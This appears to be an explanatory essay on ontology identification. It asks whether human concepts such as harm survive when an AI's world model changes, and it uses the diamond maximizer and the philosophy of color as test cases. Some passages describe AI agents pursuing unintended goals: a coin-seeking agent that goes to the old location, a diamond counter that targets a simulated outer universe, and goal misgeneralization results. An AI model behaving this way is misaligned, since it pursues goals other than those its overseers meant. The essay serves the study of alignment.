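# Whether human value concepts survive when an AI represents the world differently

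## What would it take for a concept to survive a change of world model?

In AI safety, ontology identification is the problem of giving an AI a goal that keeps its meaning when the AI changes how it represents the world. People state their goals in terms of harm, persons and consent, or of everyday objects such as tables, chairs and strawberries. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov* points out that these are variables in human models of the world, while an AI plans using its own internal representations. If nothing in those representations resembles harm, an instruction to avoid harm may no longer refer to anything, or may refer to something other than what the person meant. Philosophers have argued for centuries over a similar puzzle about color, which people plainly see even though physics can apparently do without it.

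### World models, ontologies and reference

A world model is the internal representation an agent uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will do. Someone who leaves home early on wet mornings because rain delays the bus is using one. A world model need not be complete. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a model of the atmosphere includes only what matters to the forecast. Broadly capable agents seem to need a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that in a finite, fully observed environment, any agent that can reach a varied enough set of multi-step goals with a bounded failure rate must have learned a predictive model of that environment. Their proof starts from a given list of possible states, so it doesn't establish which internal units the agent uses to track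 them.

Those units make up the agent's ontology, the kinds of things and properties that its world model treats as basic. *Three kinds of ontological foundations* (Wentworth, 2025) gives the example of a water bottle. People see the bottle as a thing but don't see its left half as one, though both are lumps of matter. Two models can make all the same predictions and still differ in their internal structure, a point that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

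Not everyone accepts that neural networks have ontologies. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many researchers look for them but few give reasons to expect them. The doubt is fair, but the problem remains even if networks don't sort anything into kinds. We can still ask whether a network's internal state carries enough information to tell injured people from uninjured ones.

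Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or property it is about. "Salt" on a shopping list refers to a certain white mineral, and did so before anyone had heard of sodium. The extension of a concept is the set of things it correctly applies to. For "salt", that includes every grain in every kitchen and mine. A shopper can refer to salt and still be wrong about its extension, for example by mistaking a jar of sugar for salt.

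An ontology shift is a change in an agent's world model that replaces its basic units, so that goals stated in the old units may no longer apply. In an early treatment, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, the goal has no defined value until someone translates it. De Blanc offered one method for doing so. Humans go through something similar. The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that depended on it.

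### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The task is to program an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a precise definition, so using it avoids the need to define a concept like happiness. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

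Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe is a huge system of classical atoms, written in a fixed format where a carbon atom is always an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers can then write the goal as a short piece of code that goes through a predicted future, counts every type-6 object whose list holds exactly four type-6 objects, and returns the total. The fixed format makes this possible. If the agent could use any program that predicts its webcam data, the programmers would have no general rule for finding the diamonds inside it.

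Then experiments turn up evidence of nuclei and quantum fields. The agent cannot adopt quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses has that form. Its best remaining explanation is that the universe consists of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer, also built of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The counting code still runs, but it now counts diamonds in the outer universe, the one that houses the computer. Ordinary diamonds, which on this hypothesis are patterns in the computer's memory, add nothing to the score. The agent therefore acts to increase diamond in the outer universe, though it is unclear what that would look like in practice.

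Widening the range of hypotheses does not help by itself. In *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, the agent can entertain quantum universes but keeps the old code, which looks for carbon atoms in them, finds none, and returns zero. The score for an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h*) · D(*h*, *a*)

where *h* ranges over hypotheses, P(*h*) is the probability of each on the evidence, and D(*h*, *a*) is the diamond count the code expects if *h* is true and the agent does *a*. For every quantum hypothesis D is zero, whatever the action. So if the evidence puts 99.9999 percent of the probability on quantum universes, that entire share drops out of the comparison between actions, and the last 0.0001 percent decides what the agent does. An agent that gives quantum universes no weight in its beliefs and one that gives them no weight in its goal end up behaving alike.

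A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei could easily use common sense to conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital uses the term "rebinding" for this step of rewriting the goal so that it applies to the new units and still picks out what the old goal was for. The entry doesn't offer even a candidate formula for it.

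One difficulty is that the new definition has to settle cases that never came up under the old one. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons, while the most common form of carbon has six of each. It bonds the same way but weighs more, and the old definition, "type 6", doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital gives the chimpanzee as a similar case. When people think of minds as wholes, nearly everything they meet is clearly a person or clearly not one. Once they divide minds into parts, they find that the chimpanzee has some of them, such as means-end reasoning and empathy, but has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Any definition of "person" in terms of those parts will either include the chimpanzee or exclude it. Rebinding is therefore partly a decision about what to value, which can't be settled by physics. The agent can't always leave that decision to its programmers,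 because its definition of "programmer" may itself mention carbon atoms.

A commenter on the entry objects that the problem is an artifact of the toy example, since writing a goal by hand in a fixed ontology is an obvious dead end. The commenter argues that a realistic agent would learn from perception what a "programmer" is, and that the same mechanism would keep the concept attached to programmers as the agent's physics improved. This seems right as a reply to the hand-coded agent, and it has a precedent in chemistry, where chemists kept talking about carbon after the discovery of the nucleus. But it assumes that the learned concept tracked the right thing to begin with, and that the agent's goal stays tied to the concept as the concept changes. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

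The tutorial suggests that the problem is less exotic than quantum physics makes it look. One obstacle is not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of, which it calls an unknown territory. Another is not knowing where the AI's model represents them, which it calls an unknown map. The map problem should arise much sooner, because an AI might revise its representation just to save computation, and programmers who had located "carbon" in the old representation would no longer know where to find it.

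The tutorial also offers some hope, because a realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. A goal defined at the upper level, in terms of "that sparkly hard stuff", might stay the same while the lower levels changed. The tutorial could not formalize how such a model should update, however.

### Three questions that come apart

The story of the diamond maximizer conflates three things that could go wrong. The recovery question is whether the AI's model contains, or can compute, anything that matches the human concept. The reference question is whether the AI's word or internal concept refers to what the human one refers to. The motive question is whether the AI's motives attach to that thing.

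The concept of diamond can be recovered from the world model of the agent that could think only in classical atoms. Its winning hypothesis includes a complete simulation of quantum physics, which contains nuclei with six protons, each bonded to four others. The agent therefore has all the information about diamonds it would need, but no motive to use it, because its goal counts something else. Reference is harder to judge. The agent's "carbon" may refer to ordinary carbon under a mistaken theory, as a nineteenth-century chemist's word did, or to a kind of indivisible atom that does not exist. The answer depends on what fixes reference, which philosophers dispute.

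The reference question also comes up in work on honesty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer to a question about a variable Y as the value that the AI's own model makes most probable, given what the AI observes. This definition requires Y to be in the AI's model, so they assume that the AI's model and the true model of the environment have the same variables. They leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model. If Y is harm, an AI with no such variable has no probability to report when asked whether anyone was harmed. It might compute a stand-in from other variables, but then something has to make that stand-in what the question was about.

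An AI could do well on recovery and reference and still fail on motive. Friedl and colleagues prove that when two goals call for the same actions everywhere in training, a training method that accepts any capable agent may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In a small case described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This shows that the agent's behavior was tied to the location, but not whether its network represented the coin. The agent could have made the same mistake even if the network had represented the coin perfectly.

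### Recoverable and lost categories

Temperature is not a basic unit of a model that tracks individual molecules, but it can be computed from the molecules' speeds. A category is recoverable if, like temperature, it can be computed from information the model keeps, and lost if the model has discarded that information. If *z* is the model's internal state and C the category, C is recoverable when some function *f* gives C = *f*(*z*). It is lost when a situation with C and a situation without it produce the same *z*, since no function of *z* can then distinguish them. A category can also be partly recoverable. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall between two agents' concepts as a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about one agent's concept that remains once the other's is known, which is zero when the known concept fully determines the other.

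Designers of world models discard information on purpose. In *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) argues that an internal state is better when it keeps what its job requires and drops what interferes. Kim places existing systems on a scale from those that can rebuild the whole image to those that keep little beyond what bears on reward. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to plan in games without knowing the rules, belongs toward the reward end. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is trained to match rewards, values and good moves, but not to predict the next image, so such a model can make good decisions even if it reproduces pixels badly.

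In a board game, this doesn't matter. But a delivery robot could have the same type of model and be rewarded for delivering parcels on time. Its reward would be the same whether a pedestrian it brushed past was frightened or merely surprised, so training would not push the model to distinguish the two. If the designers later instructed the robot not to frighten people, its model would have no representation of fright for the instruction to refer to. The camera footage might still show the difference, but the designers would have to go back to it and retrain the model.

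By contrast, an AI that is good at nearly everything is more likely to have recoverable categories than lost ones. Kim restates a standard result that an agent with exact probabilities over the hidden states of its environment, and a correct model of how they change, can compute optimal values for any reward defined on those states. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the guaranteed accuracy of the agent's model also rises as the agent masters longer chains of goals. However, the theorem does not require an agent to learn very rare transitions, and some of the harms people most want to prevent are rare.

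Recoverability is also a weak requirement. If the physical facts fix all the others, a perfect simulation of a city contains enough information to determine who in the city is in pain. But the function from particles to pain is one of a vast number of functions of particles, and nothing in the simulation identifies it. Arbital gives an extreme example, a program that predicts well because it simulates a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and makes the predictions. To get a diamond count from that program, one would have to find the civilization, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond, if it had one.

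Today's language models learn from human text, so a world model without human categories is hypothetical.

### Why color is the test case

On Arbital's account, humans evolved a set of standard mental representations, along with desires that bind to them. One is a three-dimensional color space, in which coordinates such as hue, saturation and lightness can specify any color a person with ordinary vision can see. The pleasure people take in a flowering landscape binds to colors in that space, not to wavelengths. Another represents other people, by something like simulating their minds, and the wish not to be embarrassed in front of others binds to that. Neither desire responds when a person pictures a configuration of atoms instead. On this reading, a person who hears from Democritus that there are "in reality only atoms and the void", and despairs of finding love or people there, is in much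 the same position as the diamond maximizer when it learns that atoms have nuclei.

If that is right, a change of world model threatens color and personhood in the same way, but color is much easier to study. When two people apply "harm" differently, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about morals, disagree about facts, or mean different things by the word. But hardly anyone disputes that ripe tomatoes are red. Scientists know in detail what happens to light between the tomato and the eye, and some people have used color words all their lives without ever seeing a color. People largely agree on the cases and the physics, but philosophers still disagree about whether redness is a property of the tomato, a power the tomato has to affect viewers, or something viewers project onto it. The answer affects what an AI without a color space would be missing.

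## What are colors, and why might an accurate account of the world leave them out?

Physicists can describe everything that happens between a tomato and an eye without using the word "red". Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometers (billionths of a meter), and daylight is a mixture of all of them. A surface absorbs some of the light that lands on it and reflects the rest. The fraction it reflects at each wavelength is its reflectance. A ripe tomato reflects much of the long-wavelength light and little of the rest. The light that reaches the eye at each wavelength is the strength of the illumination multiplied by the reflectance, so the same tomato sends different light to the eye at noon and under a kitchen lamp.

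People with ordinary color vision have three types of cone, cells in the retina that respond mainly to short, medium or long wavelengths. Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024), in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color*, explain that a single cone's signal doesn't indicate which wavelengths produced it. A dim light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can produce the same signal as a bright light at one it absorbs poorly. A spectrum can have a different value at every wavelength, but the eye reduces it to three numbers, and no later processing can recover the lost information.

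Many physical differences in light are invisible to us. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color*, pure light of 577 nanometers looks yellow, and an equal mix of 540 and 670 nanometers looks the same yellow. Lights or surfaces that differ physically but look the same color to a given observer under given lighting are called metamers. Television depends on metamers, since a screen can show a yellow lemon without giving off the same mix of wavelengths that a lemon reflects.

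The brain then compares the cones' signals. *Into the Rabbit Hole*, the opening of a short book on the metaphysics of color, describes an influential theory that the brain does this through two channels, one running from red to green and the other from yellow to blue. A person sees pure red when the red–green channel responds in the red direction and the yellow–blue channel is neutral. People also divide the colors they see into named categories. In an interview in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Jenny Bosten pointed out that the rainbow is physically continuous and that its seven colors are a product of history and culture.

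### Two surfaces that match

A toy example shows how metamers, surfaces that reflect light differently but look the same, arise. Suppose the visible spectrum has only four bands and an eye has three receptors. The first adds up the light in bands 1 and 2, the second in bands 2 and 3, and the third in bands 3 and 4. Surface A reflects 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 of the light in the four bands, and surface B reflects 0.3 in every band. Under light with an intensity of 1 in each band, every receptor's total is 0.6 for both surfaces, so the eye can't tell them apart.

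Under light of strength 10 in every band, surface A reflects (4, 2, 4, 2) and surface B reflects (3, 3, 3, 3). The receptors add neighboring bands, so they respond (6, 6, 6) to both, and the surfaces match. If the light in band 1 doubles, A reflects (8, 2, 4, 2) and B reflects (6, 3, 3, 3). The responses are now (10, 6, 6) and (9, 6, 6), so the surfaces no longer match. The same thing happens when a fabric and a paint match in the store but look different at home.

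Surfaces A and B match under even light because their differences cancel in every receptor. A reflects 0.1 more than B in bands 1 and 3 and 0.1 less in bands 2 and 4, and each receptor adds a band where A is higher to one where A is lower. Any multiple of the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) would cancel in the same way, so B matches a continuous range of surfaces, from (0, 0.6, 0, 0.6) to (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0). With four bands and three receptors, surfaces can differ invisibly in one independent way. If we measured real spectra in 31 bands, three cone types would leave 28 such ways.

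The lighting also affects which surfaces match. Surface C in the table matches B under the uneven light but not under the even light.

| Surface | Reflectance in bands 1 to 4 | Response, light (10, 10, 10, 10) | Response, light (20, 10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 6, 6, 6 | 10, 6, 6 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 6, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6 |
| C | 0.35, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 5.5, 6, 6 | 9, 6, 6 |

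### What an AI with a spectrometer would be missing

A spectrometer measures the light in each band separately. An AI that perceived the world through one would distinguish A from B, because they differ in all four bands. Its model of the surfaces would be more accurate than ours, but it would have no reason from the measurements to group A with B.

To group surfaces as we do, the AI would also need the receptor weights, which are how much each band contributes to each receptor. It could then multiply each reflectance by the light, add bands 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and group the surfaces whose three sums match. With the weights, then, the AI could recover the category "looks the same as B" from its world model. But the weights are facts about eyes, so an AI that had studied only surfaces and light would have no reason to choose those weights over others.

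An animal might have receptors that respond to band 1 alone, to bands 2 and 3 together, and to band 4 alone. Under even light, A gives it (4, 6, 2) and B gives it (3, 6, 3), so it can tell them apart. But it cannot tell B from a surface D that reflects (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), which also gives (3, 6, 3). Our toy eye easily separates B from D, since its response to D is (7, 6, 5). Both ways of grouping are functions of the same four measurements, and physics gives no reason to prefer either. Unlike an AI with a spectrometer, an AI with a camera built like this animal's eye could not tell B from D in a single look under even light, although we can.

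Honeybees, like people, have three receptor types, but theirs respond to ultraviolet light and not to red. *Into the Rabbit Hole* describes a flower that looks plain yellow to people but would have two colors for a bee, because its center reflects ultraviolet. Hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow bands of light, are already something like the AI's spectrometer. In *Differentiating Biological Colours with Few and Many Sensors*, researchers used one to sample 14 colored targets and recovered a single reflectance spectrum for each pixel. With an ordinary three-channel camera, they always got a set of possible spectra, and the set was largest for colors near middle gray.

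One objection is that metamers are too rare to matter. Morimoto and colleagues took the reflectances of 20,132 flowers, fruits, leaves, skin samples and manufactured objects, and simulated how every pair, about 203 million, would look at 81 angles of tilt in ten real lighting environments. For ordinary color vision, only about 6 pairs in 100,000 matched at any angle. Tilting the surfaces so that they caught light from another part of the scene made 88.5 percent of the matching pairs distinguishable outdoors and 81.5 percent indoors. For people with only two cone types, matches were 14 to 21 times as common, though tilting made most of those distinguishable too. These figures come from a simulation with matte surfaces and no human viewers, but a study of real objects also supports the objection. *Color constancy in real-world settings* found no significant correlation between how stable an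 object's color looked under different lights and how exposed it was, in theory, to metamers.

*Rethinking Colour Constancy* replies that metamers are only the extreme case of a more general effect. A change in the light can make two surfaces look more or less alike in color, even if they never match exactly.

Color words group things much more loosely than exact matching does, so the rarity of exact matches doesn't help the AI much. People distinguish many blues and call them all "blue". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sapphires, lapis, dyes, the sky and television screens as things that look blue for very different physical reasons. The entry argues that the physical conditions behind a color are a hodgepodge if we leave viewers out, because only the experience they cause unites them. Some realists dispute this. If the entry is right, though, an AI could know every physical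 condition that makes things look blue and still have no reason to group them together.

### Normal observers disagree

Even people with normal color vision differ, though the example so far has assumed that everyone has the same receptors. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* mentions two physical causes: a pigment in the retina that filters light before it reaches the cones, and the lens, which transmits light differently as it ages. Suppose band 1 has the shortest wavelengths and an older viewer's lens absorbs a fifth of the light in that band. Under even light, the first receptor's response is now 5.2 for A and 5.4 for B, so the surfaces that matched for the younger viewer differ slightly for the older one.

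People disagree much more about which color a light is. Researchers test this with unique hues, the hues that look unmixed. Unique green, for example, is a green with no trace of blue or yellow. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reports that normal observers place it anywhere from 490 to 555 nanometers. Some people call lights at the low end of that range unique blue, and others call lights at the high end unique yellow. In an experiment with 50 people, only 15 picked the most popular choice, 503 nanometers, and the others chose lights between 490 and 517. Whichever of these lights one person calls unique green, most of the others will see a little blue or yellow in it.

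Webster (2019) notes that color judgments vary widely in ways that neither the eye's sensitivity nor the environment readily explains. The differences are also uncorrelated across color categories, so someone whose green is shifted toward yellow need not have an unusual blue. Language doesn't fully explain the variation either, since according to *NICE*, a study of how people categorize colors, speakers of different languages sometimes agree better on the best example of a color than speakers of the same language do. In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, participants chose the warmest and coolest hues at three levels of brightness, and their choices at one level correlated at around 0.9 with those at the others, so the variation isn't just carelessness.

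So there is no single set of human weights for the AI to find. If the differences between people all came from something simple, like a yellowed lens, the AI could adjust one number for each person. Webster's evidence suggests it would need to learn much more about each person than that.

How much an AI must learn to use "green" as different people do depends on what those people disagree about. The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente compares "green" with "hot". Two people can disagree over whether water at 35 degrees is hot and both be right, because they set the threshold at different points on the same temperature scale. If "green" works like that, the AI needs one scale and a threshold for each speaker. Hansen objects that people also disagree about comparisons. One viewer finds a light of 500 nanometers greener than one of 510, while another finds the reverse. Two people can't disagree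 in this way about which of two things is hotter unless one of them has made a mistake. Hansen thinks that someone who believes colors are objective can still answer this objection. Even so, to use "green" and "greener" as a particular person does, an AI would have to learn how that person orders the lights as well as where they draw the line.

The disagreement is mostly about fine shades and boundaries. *Into the Rabbit Hole* observes that people who ask for the red folder generally get the right one. An AI that only had to fetch folders could rely on average human color vision and rarely go wrong. It would have more trouble painting a wall pure green, because most people would see some blue or yellow in whatever shade it chose.

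### Does anything have a color?

Many scientists who have studied color have concluded that objects don't have it, at least in the way we think they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) names Galileo, Newton and Maxwell among them, and quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who wrote that people are "fundamentally mistaken" to believe that blood looks red because it is red. Palmer accepts that physical properties of the blood cause us to see red, but thinks those properties differ in important ways from the color we see.

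The main argument for leaving colors out is that we don't need them to explain why things look colored. A scientist can explain why someone sees a red ball by describing the ball's surface, the light it reflects, and the signals in the eye and brain, without mentioning redness as a further property of the ball. If we should credit objects only with the properties needed to explain what they do, then we shouldn't credit the ball with redness. Shape is different because it explains why the ball rolls as well as why it looks round.

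Differences between viewers add to the difficulty. Suppose a chip looks pure blue to one normal viewer and greenish blue to another. *Into the Rabbit Hole* sets out three options. If both viewers are right, the chip has two different colors all over at the same time. If only one of them, or some third person, is right, nobody can say what makes that person's eyes the correct ones. If nobody is right, all visual experience is partly an illusion, since everything we see looks colored.

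A property can be real even if it appears different to different observers. The same water can feel warm to one swimmer and cool to another, and it still has a temperature. Temperature differs from color, though, in that we know what it is apart from how things feel, and a thermometer can measure it. Rosenqvist (2023), in *Philosophy of Color*, describes a thought experiment about aliens who see red where we see green and squares where we see circles. Many people would say the aliens are wrong about the shapes but hesitate to say they are wrong about the colors. This suggests that we already treat color as depending on the viewer in a way that shape does not. But Rosenqvist notes that some people feel just as strongly that each thing has one true color.

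### Johnston's test

Before deciding whether anything is colored, we need to know what a property would have to be like to count as a color. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, starts by dividing our beliefs about color into core and peripheral ones. If a peripheral belief turns out to be false, we have learned something new about color. If a core belief turns out to be false, we have trouble saying what it was false of, because we seem to have lost the subject. Johnston takes the shade canary yellow as his example and gives five beliefs with a claim to be in the core:

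1. Paradigms: some of the things we take to be clear examples of canary yellow, such as certain canaries, really are canary yellow.
2. Explanation: a thing's being canary yellow sometimes causes us to see it as canary yellow.
3. Unity: canary yellow has its own place among the colors because of what it is and what they are. It is not a shade of blue, for example.
4. Perceptual availability: we can be justified in believing that something is canary yellow just by looking at it, given the ordinary background beliefs that go with seeing.
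5. Revelation: seeing canary yellow in the normal way tells us everything about what canary yellow is in itself.

Johnston argues that nothing can satisfy all five, because Explanation and Revelation conflict. If Explanation is true, canary yellow must be among the causes of our seeing it. Scientists have narrowed the causes down to the microscopic structure of the surface, its disposition to reflect light in certain proportions, and its disposition to look canary yellow to us. Revelation rules out structure and reflectance, since a person can look at canaries for a lifetime and learn nothing about either.

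The disposition to look canary yellow does better. Johnston recalls eating an apricot on a rough sea crossing and feeling sick. Once he took the nausea to be the effect of the apricot's power to nauseate him, he knew everything about what that power is, though not the chemistry behind it. Perhaps seeing yellow can acquaint us with a power to look yellow in the same way. But most colors don't look like powers. A highlight on a polished car moves as the viewer moves and fades as the light fades, so it looks like something that depends on both. A canary's yellow looks like a steady feature of the bird. If Revelation were true, the yellow would be just as it looks, so it could not be a disposition either.

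We could keep both beliefs only by supposing that colors are extra causes of our experience that always act together with the causes scientists know about. Johnston calls that bizarre and concludes that if we insist on every core belief about color, the external world is not colored.

Johnston thinks it would be a mistake to stop there. No sharp line separates the beliefs that give a word its meaning from those we merely hold about the thing, so we can give up some of our core beliefs about color and still be talking about color. The useful question is how much we have to give up before we can truthfully say that things are colored. Johnston answers that we have to give up only Revelation, and he argues that dispositions to look colored satisfy the other four core beliefs.

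Microscopic structures do less well, because they cannot satisfy both Unity and Availability. If canary yellow is a microscopic structure, scientists might discover that it has more in common with the structures behind the blues than those structures have with one another. On the simplest version of this view, canary yellow would then be a shade of blue, but everyone knows that it isn't, just from seeing the colors. A defender could reply that no structure counts as canary yellow unless it has the right similarities to the others. But then nobody could know that a canary is yellow without laboratory results. Dispositions avoid the problem, because teal and turquoise are similar in virtue of the similar experiences they tend to produce, and anyone who sees them can tell.

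Johnston's result depends on his list of beliefs about color, which not everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Revelation sounds more like something a philosopher would come up with than an ordinary belief. It also doubts that people need to grasp Unity to use the word "yellow", since working out a full ordering of the colors takes experience. Johnston himself reports disagreement about Revelation. The philosopher David Hilbert regards something close to it as a fallacy, in which case we lose nothing by giving it up. Galen Strawson thinks that color words are for properties whose whole nature can be revealed in experience. If Strawson is right, the properties that Johnston's account preserves aren't colors.

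Johnston's method doesn't depend on this list. He says it applies to many if not all concepts, and it works as a general test of whether a concept survives a discovery. To apply it, we list the beliefs with a claim to be core, find out what the discovery leaves in the world, and see how many of the beliefs each candidate satisfies. If one satisfies enough of them, the concept survives in a revised form. The concept of carbon passes easily, because the discovery of the nucleus overturned the belief that atoms are indivisible but left most other beliefs about carbon intact. The concept of a witch fails, because none of the people accused of witchcraft had magical powers, and nothing else about them comes close to making them witches.

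Our core beliefs about harm might include that breaking a child's arm is a clear case of it, that the harm explains why onlookers are upset, that harm could not turn out to be a kind of benefit, and that people can often recognize harm when they see it. Some would add that anyone who has been badly hurt already knows everything about what makes harm bad. An accurate physical account of the world might show that last belief to be false without contradicting the others. By Johnston's standard, we would then have learned something about harm without having to conclude that it doesn't exist.

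Sometimes more than one property passes the test. Canaries have both the microscopic structure and the disposition to look yellow, so the facts about canaries don't settle which one we should call their color. Johnston says human interests should decide. He prefers dispositions because we value being acquainted with the things we see, and he thinks vision can acquaint us with a power to look yellow but not with a microscopic structure. An AI that applied the test to one of our concepts would therefore need to know what we want the concept for, as well as what the world contains. The diamond maximizer's programmers faced the same kind of choice about carbon-14.

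### Three answers

Philosophers have defended three main accounts of what colors are, and each has a counterpart for values. Realists hold that colors are properties things have whether or not anyone responds to them, and many identify colors with reflectances or other physical properties. Dispositionalists such as Johnston hold that colors are dispositions to look certain ways to certain viewers under certain conditions. Projectivists hold that when we see color in an object, we attribute to it something that comes from our own experience, much as a toothache seems to be in the tooth.

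David Hume compared values to colors in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He asked the reader to examine a willful murder and look for the fact that makes it a vice. The reader will find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice, until they look inward and find their own feeling of disapproval. Hume concluded that vice and virtue are like sounds, colors, heat and cold, which the philosophers of his time took to be "perceptions in the mind" rather than qualities of objects. He added that this discovery has little or no influence on practice, since nothing concerns us more than our own feelings of pleasure and uneasiness. That may be true of people, who keep having these feelings whatever they believe about them, but an AI might not have them.

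## If harm is a real property, will an accurate world model contain it?

If harm were a feature of the world in the way that mass is, an AI that never felt disapproval could still learn about it, because an accurate enough model of the world would include it. Color realists make the same kind of claim about color, and some of them have said exactly which physical property each color is, so we can check how much an AI would gain if they were right.

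In *Color realism and color science*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) argue that tomatoes really are red and that redness is a type of reflectance. They suspect that most color scientists would disagree. Two things can be the same red and still reflect light differently, so they take redness to be a set of reflectances rather than a single one. A surface is red if its reflectance belongs to the set.

The four-band example shows how such a type can be independent of viewers. Surfaces A and B match under even light, and a realist can say that the color they share is the property of having a reflectance whose neighboring bands add up to 0.6. This description doesn't mention eyes, and the surfaces would have the property in the dark or after everyone had died. An AI with a spectrometer could check for it with three additions.

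Byrne and Hilbert argue that needing eyes like ours to see color doesn't show that color depends on us. Similarly, a thermostat can't detect that a room is below 65 degrees Fahrenheit unless someone has set its dial correctly, but the room's temperature doesn't depend on the dial. They also warn against confusing an experience with what it represents. The experience of seeing a tomato isn't red, any more than the word "red" is.

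Nothing about light explains why these reflectances belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the realist's grouping is very arbitrary, along with Byrne and Hilbert's reply, which specifies each group by the responses its members can produce in the visual system. On their view, the visual system selects the types but doesn't create them. The encyclopedia also describes an argument from the philosopher Edward Averill, who points out that normal eyes could easily have changed so that some yellow things came to look red while their surfaces stayed the same. A realist can say that those things would keep their old color, but nobody would then see that color or have a word for it.

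Surfaces B and D, which looked the same to the animal with different receptors, also share a property. Both reflect 0.3 in each outer band and a combined 0.6 in the middle two. This property is as real as the one B shares with A. So is every other set of reflectances, including countless sets that no creature has ever had a use for.

Byrne and Hilbert compare their question to asking what humans can digest, as opposed to what people call "food". The comparison also shows the limits of their realism. What humans can digest is an objective matter, and an alien chemist could work it out, but the alien would have no reason to sort substances that way unless it wanted to feed us. If harm is a type of bodily and mental condition, an AI could likewise have all the facts about harm and no reason to group them.

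### What would make "harm" refer to one real property?

Moral realists need to explain how a moral word comes to refer to one real property among so many. Richard Boyd gave a causal account in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). On his account, a word refers to a property when the property regulates the word's use. This means that causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, that meet important human needs. They form a cluster because having some of them makes it easier to have the others. As people learn from experience which ways of living meet these needs, their use of "good" comes to fit the cluster better, much as their use of "healthy" improved with medicine.

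Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons gave a counterexample to Boyd's account in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991). They suppose that the property that regulates the word "right" on Earth is consequentialist, so it depends on results. On a distant planet otherwise like ours, the property that regulates "right" forbids some acts whatever their results. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do and to criticize each other. On Boyd's account, a visitor from Earth who calls a certain lie right and a local who calls it wrong could both be speaking truly about different properties. Horgan and Timmons expect us to find this implausible, because the two seem to disagree. If the word were "water" and the planets had chemically different liquids, the two would realize they were talking about different things and drop the argument.

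Suppose the property that regulates an AI's use of "harm" is loss of bodily function. If a campaign of humiliation leaves everyone physically well, the AI will report that nobody was harmed. On Boyd's account, that report could be true in the AI's sense of the word, and we couldn't call it a mistake. A realist might correctly reply that we and the AI would still disagree about what to do, but the fact that harm is a real property wouldn't settle that disagreement.

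Another reply draws on David Lewis, who argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others. Mass and charge are perfectly natural, while being either a cow or a teapot is very unnatural. A word's reference depends partly on how people use the word and partly on how natural the candidates are. Philosophers call the influence of naturalness reference magnetism. People who mistook pyrite for gold were still using a word for the element, because the element is far more natural than the mixed collection of things they called gold.

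Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson apply the idea in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016). Suppose that use of "right" on Earth fits property C in 95 percent of cases, that use on the other planet fits property D in 95 percent, and that both fit a third property N in 88 percent. If use alone determined reference, the word would refer to C on Earth and D on the other planet. But if N is natural enough to make up for fitting use seven percentage points less well, the word refers to N on both planets. The visitor and the local then disagree about the same property, and at least one of them is wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI with unusual habits of speech could still be talking about harm.

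This argument assumes that a property like N exists. For Lewis, a property is more natural the more simply we can define it in terms of the perfectly natural ones, and any definition of harm in terms of particles would be enormously long. A defender can answer that the same is true of species and inflation, which biologists and economists refer to without difficulty. But species and inflation seem natural because they help explain what happens, so the realist has to show that harm explains something too.

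### Does a predictor need moral facts?

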